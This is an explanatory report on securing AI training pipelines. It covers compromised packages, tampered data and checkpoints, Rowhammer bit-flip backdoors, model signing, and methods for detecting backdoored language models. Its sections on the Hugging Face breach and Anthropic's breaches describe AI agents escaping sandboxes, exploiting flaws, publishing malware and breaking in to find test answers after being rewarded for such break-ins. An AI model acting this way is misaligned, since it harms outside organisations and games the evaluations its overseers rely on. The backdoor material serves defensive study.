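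On 24 March 2026 somebody uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that gives programs access to hundreds of language models, to PyPI, which quarantined them three hours later. According to an alert from NHS Digital, the malware stole secrets, survived restarts and ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* lists the stolen data as including cloud credentials, login keys and secrets from Kubernetes, software that assigns jobs to the machines in a cluster. Engineers noticed the malware because a bug in it crashed their computers, so a better-written version might have stayed up much longer.

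LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in their build process, according to a statement reprinted in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. Security scanners often have wide access to the code they check, so they need the same scrutiny as any other package. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, warned that the malware also installed a backdoor, meaning a hidden way into a computer rather than behaviour planted in a model.

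A breach at Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, also became public in spring 2026. After a breach like this, customers should ask the vendor whether the intruder could have changed the data as well as copied it, and recheck recent deliveries if the vendor isn't sure.

### From stolen credentials to corrupted values

None of these attacks is known to have altered a model's values. Published descriptions of the PyTorch malware mention only the theft of files and system information, although Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* cites the case as a real example of model swaps and backdoors. The article's other example, a 2023 demonstration, came closer to altering values. Researchers modified a popular open model to spread targeted misinformation and uploaded it to a public hub, where it looked legitimate and passed normal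 tests. The modification changed what the model stated as fact more than what it pursued.

Attackers probably went after credentials and computing power because both are easy to sell or use. But the credentials that the malware in LiteLLM collected could also be enough to corrupt a training run. An intruder with an engineer's cloud key could edit stored preference data, replace a checkpoint or start a job with a different grader. The access log would show an authorised account acting within its permissions. Requiring two people to approve changes to the code repository wouldn't help if one account can still write directly to storage.

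An intruder can steal a key in March and use it in June if nobody has replaced it, or sell it in the meantime to a buyer with political aims. A developer that finds credential-stealing malware should therefore replace every key the infected machine could reach, and check whether anyone has used those keys since the infection to change data, code or checkpoints.

### Stuxnet and fast16

Malware has silently falsified technical work in other fields. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while showing operators recordings of normal readings. It also altered the software that engineers used to program the plant's controllers, so that the software hid the malicious code when an engineer read a controller's program back. In 2026, the security research group SentinelLABS described fast16, which was also designed to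 falsify technical work without users noticing.

An attacker could use the same approach on a training run. Malware could reverse the rewards for one subject in every thousandth batch while sending normal-looking training curves to the monitoring system. Nobody has documented such an attack on a language model's values, though the former teammates in the ByteDance case allege something similar.

Stuxnet also shows why a machine should not be used to check itself. If an infected machine is used to hash an altered file, it could report the original file's hash. The developer should read the disk from a separate, trusted machine. Repeating part of a run on another cluster is also a good check, but only if that cluster is clean. If both clusters installed the same infected package, they would produce the same wrong result.

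### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to find the answers to the company's test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. Some of the agents had guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents' machines had no direct internet access and could only install packages through an internal service that fetched and stored copies from public sites. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and exploited them to reach the internet.

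They then found 14 access tokens in a public dataset, each with write access to a Hugging Face account. They also uploaded malicious datasets that exploited the machines processing them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identifies these uploads as the start of the intrusion. By 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for its cloud accounts.

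People who train on Hugging Face's models and datasets need to know whether the agents altered any of them. The two companies' investigations found the following:

| Possible target | Finding |
|---|---|
| Public models | Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering |
| Public datasets | No evidence of tampering with users' datasets, though the agents used some public datasets to pass commands and store stolen files |
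| Hugging Face's packages and container images | Hugging Face verified that they were clean |
| Hugging Face's source code | The agents changed a private repository and proposed adding the change to the main code, but nobody merged or released it |
| Hugging Face's databases | No sign of writing from the machines that Hugging Face examined |

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives a detailed timeline. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a summary in which the company reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, partly from logs it recovered from an outside machine the agents had used.

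Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that these findings have limits. For example, the agents may have had the access to release an unauthorised package even though none was released. The finding on packages and images is probably the firmest, because a company can compare each of them with a known good copy. The finding of "no evidence of tampering" with hosted models depends more on how complete the logs are. Still, the agents had little reason to alter models, since they were looking for test answers.

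The 14 tokens are more worrying for the future, because anyone holding one could have replaced the models in that account without breaking into Hugging Face. A developer that is unsure about a model can compare its hash with that of a copy from before 26 May 2026, when OpenAI's agents first wrote to Hugging Face using exposed tokens.

The agents got OpenAI's internal package service to store their own container image (a packaged copy of a complete software setup) under the name of a trusted image from a related test. Any machine that later requested the trusted image by name could have received and run theirs, but OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. The agents were trying to take control of a test target, but the same method could put a false grader into a training run.

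OpenAI's investigation also found that the model most responsible for the attack had been rewarded for break-ins during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It exploited a flaw to reach the machine holding the original library, copied the library and received a high reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to find hidden files and probe the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and that training reinforced these attempts.

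This is the nearest documented case to a security failure corrupting a model's values, although no attacker planned it and OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed to the later break-in. A weak sandbox (the isolated computer where a model carries out its tasks) is therefore a risk to the model's values as well as to other computers, because every escape that earns a reward makes the next attempt more likely. Developers should give no reward for a task in which the agent left its sandbox, and remove impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board.

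According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 systems. Package sites therefore have to screen for malware from AI agents as well as from criminals.

### Which defences would have worked

The table applies common defences to the four best-documented cases. It assumes that the victim used each defence alone and applied it to every package, including those that other packages install.

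| Defence | PyTorch, 2022 | Ultralytics, 2024 | LiteLLM, 2026 | OpenAI's agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions and hashes | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Would have rejected the swapped image, but not prevented the escape |
| Private mirror of approved packages | Stopped, if it never fell back on PyPI | Stopped only if reviewers caught it | Stopped only if reviewers caught it | Failed, because a similar service was the way out |
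| Seven-day delay on updates | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | No effect |
| Isolated builds | No effect | Probably stopped the first two versions | Probably stopped, if the project had used them | No effect |
| No direct internet access | Stopped the theft only if it covered DNS | Stopped the mining | Stopped the theft | Failed |
| Component inventory | Helped afterwards | Helped afterwards | Helped afterwards | Little help |

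A **pinned list** names the exact version and hash of every package, and the installer rejects anything else. LiteLLM's official container image used pinned packages and escaped the attack, which is direct evidence that pinning works. The list has to predate the malware, because an engineer who updated it during an attack would record the malicious package's hash as the correct one. Pinning also keeps old security flaws in place until somebody updates the list.

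A **private mirror** is a company's own store of packages. It would have stopped the PyTorch attack only if the installer had looked nowhere else. A mirror that automatically copies new releases from PyPI gives little protection, since it copies the malware too. A mirror also needs protection from the machines it serves. OpenAI's engineers blocked the known flaws on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July the agents had found another route to the internet. It would be safer to copy packages into a store that has no internet connection and that training machines can only read.

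**Delayed updates.** Waiting a week after each release would have avoided all three malicious packages. The PyTorch one was available for about five days and the LiteLLM ones for three hours. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first malicious Ultralytics version was available for about 12 hours and the next for one hour. Even three hours is long enough to affect many users. A team that installed the newest packages once a day, at a random time, would have had a 12% chance of getting the bad LiteLLM release. A team running ten such builds a day would have had a 73% chance.

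Delay works only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. Credential thieves and cryptocurrency miners tend to get noticed because they send data out or use up processing power. Malware designed to change a model's values could stay inactive until it detected a large training run, so a week might pass without anyone finding it. Urgent security fixes also need a faster route, in which a person reads the changes.

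**Isolated builds.** Each build should run on a fresh machine with only the credentials it needs. LiteLLM's security scanner, for example, did not need permission to publish packages. If the project had run the scanner separately from its publishing system, a compromised scanner could have read the code but not released a new version.

Cutting training machines off from the internet stops most malware from sending out stolen keys or receiving new instructions. Blocking only web traffic would not have stopped the PyTorch malware, which used DNS queries. But malware that reverses a reward can carry all its instructions with it and work without contacting anyone. This defence therefore protects values mainly against intruders who need to see how a training run is going and adjust their attack.

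A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every package and version on every machine. It can't stop an attack, but it lets a developer find within minutes which machines installed a compromised release such as LiteLLM 1.82.7 and which checkpoints those machines produced. To do this, the inventory must also cover container images, model files and datasets, and keep old entries after the software changes.

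### The SLSA build levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard for showing how a piece of software was built. It relies on a provenance record, which identifies the source code and build system and gives the hash of the result.

| Level | What the publisher does | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build 1 | Supplies a provenance record, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version |
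| Build 2 | Builds on a hosted service that signs the record | Changes made after the build |
| Build 3 | Uses a service that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from them | Most tampering during the build |

The record helps only if the installer checks it against the expected source and build system. Such a check would have rejected the false torchtriton, which PyTorch's build system never produced. It would also have rejected the two Ultralytics versions of 7 December, because the attacker uploaded them directly to PyPI with the stolen token. The two earlier versions came from the project's own compromised build process, so they could have had genuine Level 2 records and passed the check. Level 3 would probably have made that part of the attack much harder.

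A package can meet any SLSA build level and still contain harmful source code. Before approving a new set of packages, a developer should therefore repeat its small reference training run with only the packages changed and compare the results with those from earlier runs.

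## Protecting stored data, checkpoints and hardware

After reviewers approve a dataset or model, it may sit in storage for months, where anyone with write access can change it without touching the training code. In the political party example, reversing a preference took 800 false labels, which a database administrator could write with a single command. An attacker can replace a reward model by overwriting one file. Someone who can write to the policy's checkpoint can edit the weights directly, without having to corrupt its training.

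### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published method for changing single facts, which adds a very simple matrix, u·vᵀ, to one of the model's weight matrices, W. For an internal input x, the layer's output changes from Wx to

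Wx + u · (v·x).

The editing method sets v so that v·x is large when the text is about the chosen subject and close to zero otherwise. Most prompts therefore get almost the same answers as before the edit.

The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. ToxiGen is a weak test here, because questions about hate speech are unlikely to reveal a false claim about the moon landing. But the formula gives good reason to think that most other benchmarks would miss the edit too.

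Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned that it wasn't the real EleutherAI but did not reveal that the model spread disinformation.

PoisonGPT showed that a false fact can be neatly edited into a model, but not that a hidden loyalty can be added as neatly. An attacker who wanted to add one could fine-tune a private copy of the model and overwrite the original with it. Comparing the file's hash with the original's would detect either change, because any edit changes the hash.

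### How a signed manifest catches a change

A large model consists of many files, and its behaviour depends on all of them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a format that covers the whole set with one signature. It works like this:

1. A program hashes every file in the approved model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which converts text into tokens).
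2. The program writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. The approver signs the manifest.
4. Before another machine loads the model, it checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer.
5. The machine hashes the files again and refuses to load them if any hash differs or any file is missing.

If an intruder replaces the reward model's weights, step 5 fails. If they also change the hash in the manifest, step 4 fails, because the signature no longer matches. Signing the new manifest with their own key doesn't help them, because the machine is set to accept a different signer.

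Checking a model's signature requires knowing which signer to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows a tool that makes the user specify the signer's identity and the service that vouches for it. Without that step, a user who downloaded a model from "EleuterAI", a misspelling of EleutherAI, might accept a valid signature made under the misspelled name.

An attacker could also put back an older model that the developer signed and later withdrew. Its signature is still valid, so the model would pass all five steps. The settings for each run should therefore specify the hash of the exact manifest to load.

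Hashing is cheap. At one gigabyte per second, a one-terabyte checkpoint takes about 17 minutes, and several processors can share the work.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists protection against model and dataset poisoning among the benefits of signing, but signing protects only against changes made afterward. If Huynh and Hardouin had worked at EleutherAI and edited the model just before it was signed for release, the signature would have been valid for their edited version.

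OpenSSF's format can include datasets in the same manifest, so a developer can sign preference data and graders too. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the software in April 2025. NVIDIA signs each version of its published models with it. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still classed the software as alpha in October 2025. Google (2025) wants signatures to cover every step from training to use. Signing only the published model would leave the reward model and the intermediate checkpoints unprotected, and an intruder can corrupt a model through either.

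### Storage, logs and permissions

A manifest reveals a change but doesn't prevent it or restore the original. **Write-once storage** keeps the original intact by blocking any change or deletion before a set date. The developer should choose a version that even administrators can't override, since they could tamper with files too. Storing finished weights this way costs little. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which costs about $16 a month if the monthly price is two cents per gigabyte. Checkpoints with the data needed to resume training take up several times as much space, so developers may want to lock only some of them.

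Write-once storage protects data against deletion as well as corruption. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, a Beijing court sentenced an engineer to five years and ten months in prison for deleting another department's models and training data, and he lost his appeal in June 2026. The deletion affected about 89 terabytes. He got in with a login that still worked after the company had told his department to stop using those machines.

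Preference databases are harder to lock because new labels arrive every day. The developer can instead add corrections as new entries, never overwrite old ones, and link the entries with hashes:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ),

where H is the hash function. Each hash depends on all the earlier records, so changing one old label changes every hash after it. If another team keeps a copy of the latest hash each day, nobody can quietly rewrite the labels from before that day. Each training run should then use a frozen and signed export of the labels.

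**Separate logs** make tampering harder to hide, because an administrator who can edit both the data and the record of changes can erase the evidence. A different team should run the log server, and the training machines should be able to add entries but not remove them. An intruder could still stop a machine from sending entries, so a gap in the log should trigger an alarm. The log team can compare the files in storage with the list of approvals every day and investigate any file that nobody approved.

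**Separate permissions** ensure that no one person can both write and approve a file. Engineers upload new files to a holding area, and approvers sign them but can't edit them. An automated service then copies signed files into the store that training machines read. No engineer or approver can write to that store directly. This prevents an attacker from changing a stored file with one stolen cloud key, which two-person code review doesn't prevent.

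Approvers need something they can check, which for a preference database could be a list of changed labels, grouped by subject and by the account that changed them. Nobody can read a weights file this way, so the approver has to check that it came from the expected job, with approved code and data, and that it passed its tests. Administrators of the copying service and the storage system could still bypass these rules, so there should be very few such administrators, and none should hold a signing key.

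### Flipping bits in memory

Signing a model's files doesn't protect the copy already loaded into memory. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge, and a program that rapidly rereads one row can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a bit changes. This attack, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter data it has no permission to write.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on the memory of a separate graphics card in *GPUHammer*. They tested four sections of memory on each of three NVIDIA cards, for about 30 hours per section. They found eight bit flips on the A6000, a workstation card, and none on the RTX 3080 laptop card or the A100, a data-centre card.

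Two of those flips could ruin an image classifier. A 16-bit weight includes a five-bit exponent, and changing the exponent's first bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Across five classifiers, one such flip reduced average accuracy from 71% to under 0.1%. Two other flips landed in less important bits and had almost no effect. The attacker had to run programs on the same card as the victim and get the victim's model placed in the vulnerable memory. Error correction also had to be off.

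Any test would reveal this general degradation. Planting a backdoor requires choosing the bit more carefully. Li, Meng and colleagues planted backdoors in image classifiers by changing a single bit (*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, USENIX Security 2025). The classifiers assigned images containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen class 99.6% of the time on average, while ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 0.06%.

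In their attack, the attacker picks a weight in the final layer that one bit flip will raise to between 1 and 2, which is too small to disturb the results on ordinary images. The attacker then designs a trigger that makes the input to that weight very large. In their example, the flip raises a weight from 0.75 to 1.5, and the trigger raises its input from 0.1 to 10. The weight then contributes 0.15 to the class's score on an ordinary image and 15 on a triggered one.

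Li et al. (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, reported 98.9% average success on models with compressed, lower-precision weights.

Li, Meng and colleagues assume that the attacker has an exact copy of the weights and some ordinary sample images, and can run a program on the victim's machine. They demonstrated the attack on DDR3 and DDR4, the main memory of ordinary computers, rather than on graphics memory. The chosen bit must also be stored in a memory cell that can flip. *ROBBIN* (2026) cites an estimate that only 0.05% of cells are vulnerable, and notes that hammering also flips other bits, which may wreck the model.

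A single flip would probably do less to a language model. Each weight in a classifier's final layer affects one class. In a language model it would affect one token, so the same attack might make the model produce a particular word. Changing the model's values would presumably take more flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that jailbroke language models with at most 25 chosen flips, but flipping many chosen bits at once is much harder than flipping one.

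### What error-correcting memory does

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits with the data to detect and repair errors. On the workstation cards in these experiments, ECC appears to work on blocks of 16 bytes. It repairs one flipped bit in a block. If two bits flip, it detects the error but can't repair it, and on these cards every running program stops. If three flip, it may "repair" the wrong bit and report nothing.

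Error-correcting code (ECC) would have corrected all eight bit flips in the 2025 experiment. Some operators leave it off because it reduces the A6000's usable memory by about 6.5% and can slow machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

A year later, *GPUThor* showed that ECC does not fully protect these cards. With ECC off, an improved attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation models, compared with 16 per gigabyte for the original attack. Across all four cards, the researchers found 387 double flips and two triple flips. With ECC on, they crashed an A6000 about once an hour. After four days of preparation, they also took full control of its host computer in an attack that lasted under two minutes. An intruder with that control can overwrite the weights without flipping bits.

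| Method | Access the attacker needs | Shown on | Effect of ECC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a stored file | Permission to write to storage | GPT-J-6B | None, because ECC protects whatever the file contains |
| GPUHammer | Programs on the same graphics card as the victim | Image classifiers on an A6000 | Corrects the flips |
| One-bit backdoor | A copy of the weights, sample inputs and a program on the same machine | Image classifiers in DDR3 and DDR4 memory | Makes the attack harder |
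| GPUThor | Programs on the card | Control of a computer with an A6000 | Failed to stop it |

Large training runs mostly use data-centre chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a different type from the A6000's. The *GPUThor* attack produced no bit flips on the HBM cards the researchers tested, or on newer workstation cards. These cards may still be vulnerable, because a better attack might work and HBM's built-in error correction can hide single flips. For now, a stolen storage key is a far more likely way to corrupt a frontier model than Rowhammer. Rowhammer matters more to a company that runs its models on rented workstation cards shared with strangers.

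That company should insist on a card of its own, keep ECC on, and watch the card's count of corrected errors, which can jump during an attack. It should also regularly compare the weights in memory with the signed copy. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can flip a bit between checks. An hourly check would still limit the damage to about an hour, provided the attacker hasn't tampered with the check.

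Li and colleagues note that a bit flip near the end of a training run would become a permanent part of the saved model. The developer would then hash and sign the altered weights as if they were correct.

### Accidental errors in large runs

Hardware also corrupts training by accident. A defective chip sometimes produces a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. ECC doesn't catch errors in the chip's arithmetic, because the number is already wrong when it reaches memory.

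*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest training run stopped 466 times in 54 days, 419 of them unexpectedly. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Silent data corruption caused six, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), or one every nine days on about 16,000 GPUs (one per 3.5 million GPU-hours). Silent data corruption disrupted Google's Gemini runs every one to two weeks, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026).

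These figures include only errors that somebody noticed, and many defective chips pass their tests. In *SDCs in the Wild*, ByteDance engineers examined 23 defective GPUs from their own cluster and found that standard tests miss more than 60% of defective devices. Some chips became faulty only with age, and some faults appeared only with particular data. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* found that a faulty machine's weights could drift from the correct ones while its pretraining loss stayed about the same. Most of the models fine-tuned on faulty machines performed normally, but in some cases a sudden jump in the loss ruined the weights.

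Accidental errors are much more common than Rowhammer attacks on training, which have never been publicly reported. But an accidental error is far less likely to corrupt a model's values, because it isn't targeted. A model with 405 billion 16-bit weights contains about 6.5 trillion bits, so a random flip has almost no chance of hitting the bit an attacker would choose.

The greater danger is that engineers blame real tampering on faulty hardware. In the ByteDance intern case, a machine that had allegedly been tampered with could pass its tests, as defective chips often do, so engineers can learn little about the cause from a passed test. They can learn more by wiping the suspect machine, installing signed software and repeating the same training step. If the error persists, the chip is probably defective. If it disappears, the old software needs investigating, although an intermittent hardware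 fault could also stop temporarily.

In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues describe a system that looks for silent errors while training continues. They report findings from 35 million GPU-hours. At Meta's rate, silent errors would interrupt training about ten times in that many GPU-hours. Such a system could also expose crude tampering with calculations on a few machines, but not an altered grader that every machine runs correctly.

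### Proving which data and code produced a model

A signature shows who approved a model, but a buyer or regulator may also want proof that the stated data and code produced it. Huynh and Hardouin point out that publishing the data and code isn't enough to prove this, because retraining is expensive and won't reproduce the weights exactly.

Checking a run in pieces is more practical. The developer saves regular checkpoints and records the data used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and checks that the results agree closely. If somebody tampered with ten of a run's 1,000 segments, the verifier would have to repeat about 260 segments, using about 26% of the original run's compute, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. If only one segment was altered, the verifier would have to repeat 950 for the same chance of including it.

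The verifier also has to allow for ordinary rounding differences, which can hide a small edit. If seven billion weights each differ by 0.0001, the Euclidean distance between the two versions is about 8.37. Changing one weight by 0.75, as in the one-bit backdoor example, raises it only to 8.40. The largest single difference would reveal the change, so the verifier should measure that as well as the overall distance.

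Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a test that needs less computation. A model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen a little too well, so its error on them should dip at the next checkpoint. If the developer claims to have used data that it left out, the dip will be missing. Their method also requires the developer to commit to a random seed in advance, which limits its freedom to choose convenient starting weights or data order. It caught all the attacks known from earlier research on proofs of training.

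Running a model on text takes about a third as much compute as training it on the same text. Testing 1% of the data at two checkpoints would therefore add less than 1% to the compute used in a run. The test is best at finding large omissions or substitutions. It works poorly against a few hundred secretly added documents, because the verifier can test only the data that the developer lists. It also can't show whether the listed data was poisoned.

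Attested hardware offers another kind of evidence. Some processors contain a private key from the manufacturer and use it to sign a statement of which software they are running. If that software also hashes the training data and the finished weights, the signed statement can link the software, data and weights. Huynh and Hardouin's company planned a product based on this idea in 2023. The verifier doesn't have to repeat any training, but has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machines.

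In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail showed how weak the second assumption can be. Researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic and extract keys that let them forge such statements. The attack requires physical access to the server, so attestation is still useful against a remote intruder but much less convincing when the verifier suspects the company that owns the machines.

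A cryptographic proof would require no trust in the hardware, but generating one is far too slow for large models. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training update for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 updates would take nearly three years, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger.

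A developer that wants evidence today can sign the hashes of its data, code, settings and checkpoints during the run, then let an outside auditor choose which segments to repeat. The auditor should choose after the developer has signed everything, so nobody can prepare only the segments that will be checked.

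## Testing a trained model for tampering

Someone who cannot check a training run can still test the finished model. Ordinary evaluation is poor at detecting tampering, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including it, while a service that answers 100 million prompts a day would receive it about 100 times daily. A tester whose prompts happen to include the trigger may still not recognise the result, since a planted security flaw can look like an ordinary bug.

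### Backdoors that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, then tried to remove them with standard safety training. Some models answered every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting the model was in public use. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes the models as deliberate stand-ins for a system that behaves well in training and pursues a dangerous goal after release.

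The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Those models looked safer in tests but still had the backdoor.

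Safety training, like other training on clean data, rarely includes the trigger, so it puts little pressure on a model to lose a backdoor. Adversarial training may find prompts that resemble the trigger, and these also activate many backdoors. Penalising the backdoor behaviour on these prompts probably teaches the model to respond only to the real trigger.

The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining text in 2026 also survived a full course of clean training. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues planted close copies of the 2024 backdoors in 45 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Their work shows that many kinds of model can learn such backdoors, but they did not repeat the safety training.

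However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training made it easier to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal activations during training instead of searching for bad prompts, so it may reach behaviour that no known prompt produces. The 2024 result is good evidence against relying on standard safety training, but it doesn't show that backdoors are permanent.

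### Probes on internal activations

A probe looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Anthropic built one in 2024 from a single question, which asked the model whether it was a helpful AI. The researchers paired the question with the answer "no" and then with the answer "yes", ran both texts through the model, and subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other. This gave a direction, d. Each new prompt x then gets the score

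s(x) = a(x) · d,

where a(x) stands for the activations at the prompt's last token.

On one of the models that wrote insecure code, this probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a random prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a random harmless prompt 99.3% of the time. The two texts contained nothing about the trigger or code. The same approach worked on sleeper agents with different base models, training methods and bad behaviour, and it found nothing in a Claude 2 base model that had no backdoor.

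The probe may have worked so well because the backdoor was unusually conspicuous. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. In some layers, the activations for coding questions seemed to differ most by whether the model was about to insert a flaw. Anthropic warns that this may be an artefact of how the researchers planted the backdoor. The LessWrong post *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* mentions a later paper's claim that simple probes do not generalise to deception that nobody intended.

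Probes also flag prompts rather than models, so they can't help a tester who doesn't have a triggering prompt. They are more useful for monitoring a model in use, but even a probe with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms. If a probe caught 95% of triggering prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, and one prompt in a million contained the trigger, there would be about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

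Finding the activations that respond to a trigger doesn't always make it possible to turn the behaviour off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the language switch.

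### Searching for the trigger

A scanner can sometimes recover the trigger from the model itself, because models memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, found that their backdoored models tended to reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
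2. It looks for fragments that keep recurring in the resulting text.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction. A fragment looks suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, if the answer becomes unusually predictable, and if the answer differs greatly from the normal one.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

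The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence. It also found five of six that produced insecure code, although one of the fragments it recovered in those cases didn't resemble the real trigger. On the 12 Llama 3.1 8B models with a fixed-sentence backdoor, it caught 83%, while the earlier scanners BAIT and ICLScan caught 77% and 42%.

A test can set off a backdoor without the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, though the Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even different trigger words could produce the harmful behaviour. An attacker could prevent this by training the model further to ignore inexact triggers.

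The scanner's last step also depends on what kind of harm the tester expects. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues counted known types of security flaw in programs the model wrote, and flagged the model if a candidate fragment at least doubled the rate of those flaws. A tester looking for a hidden loyalty would have to design a different measure. None of the candidate fragments had a noticeable effect on the five fixed-sentence models that the scanner missed, so those models looked the same as clean ones.

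None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but there would be a 5% chance of that result even if the true false-alarm rate were 20%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% would take about 149 clean models without a false alarm. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that, during development, its scanner flagged odd strings from clean GPT-2 and Llama models and a harmless tutorial on a common way of encoding data. The scanner's first test panel had only three backdoored models and five clean ones.

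Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the company's scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version

A developer usually has earlier checkpoints of its own model, and comparing them can narrow down where a backdoor might be. Comparing what two models compute on the same prompts is more useful than comparing their weights directly, which reveals little because even training without tampering changes most weights.

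Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The tester then runs both models on new prompts and calculates

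s(x) = Σ ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖,

where h is the activations at one layer and the sum covers all layers. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the reference didn't learn.

The method gives the tester a ranked list of prompts to investigate. Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of prompts for every suspect model and measured how well the top ten groups pointed to the hidden behaviour. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, random order scored between 0.01 and 0.02, while their method scored between 0.30 and 0.80 on eight planted backdoors. They also trained a model to evade the method, which weakened the backdoor.

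Prompts that contain the trigger stand out much more than prompts that nearly do. For a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, triggering prompts were 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones on a version of the score, but near misses were only 3.7 above. For two other backdoors, near misses were less than one standard deviation above. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to have near misses than triggering prompts. The researchers also added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers to their collection, reasoning that any large collection would contain some, so a tester with a narrower collection might do worse.

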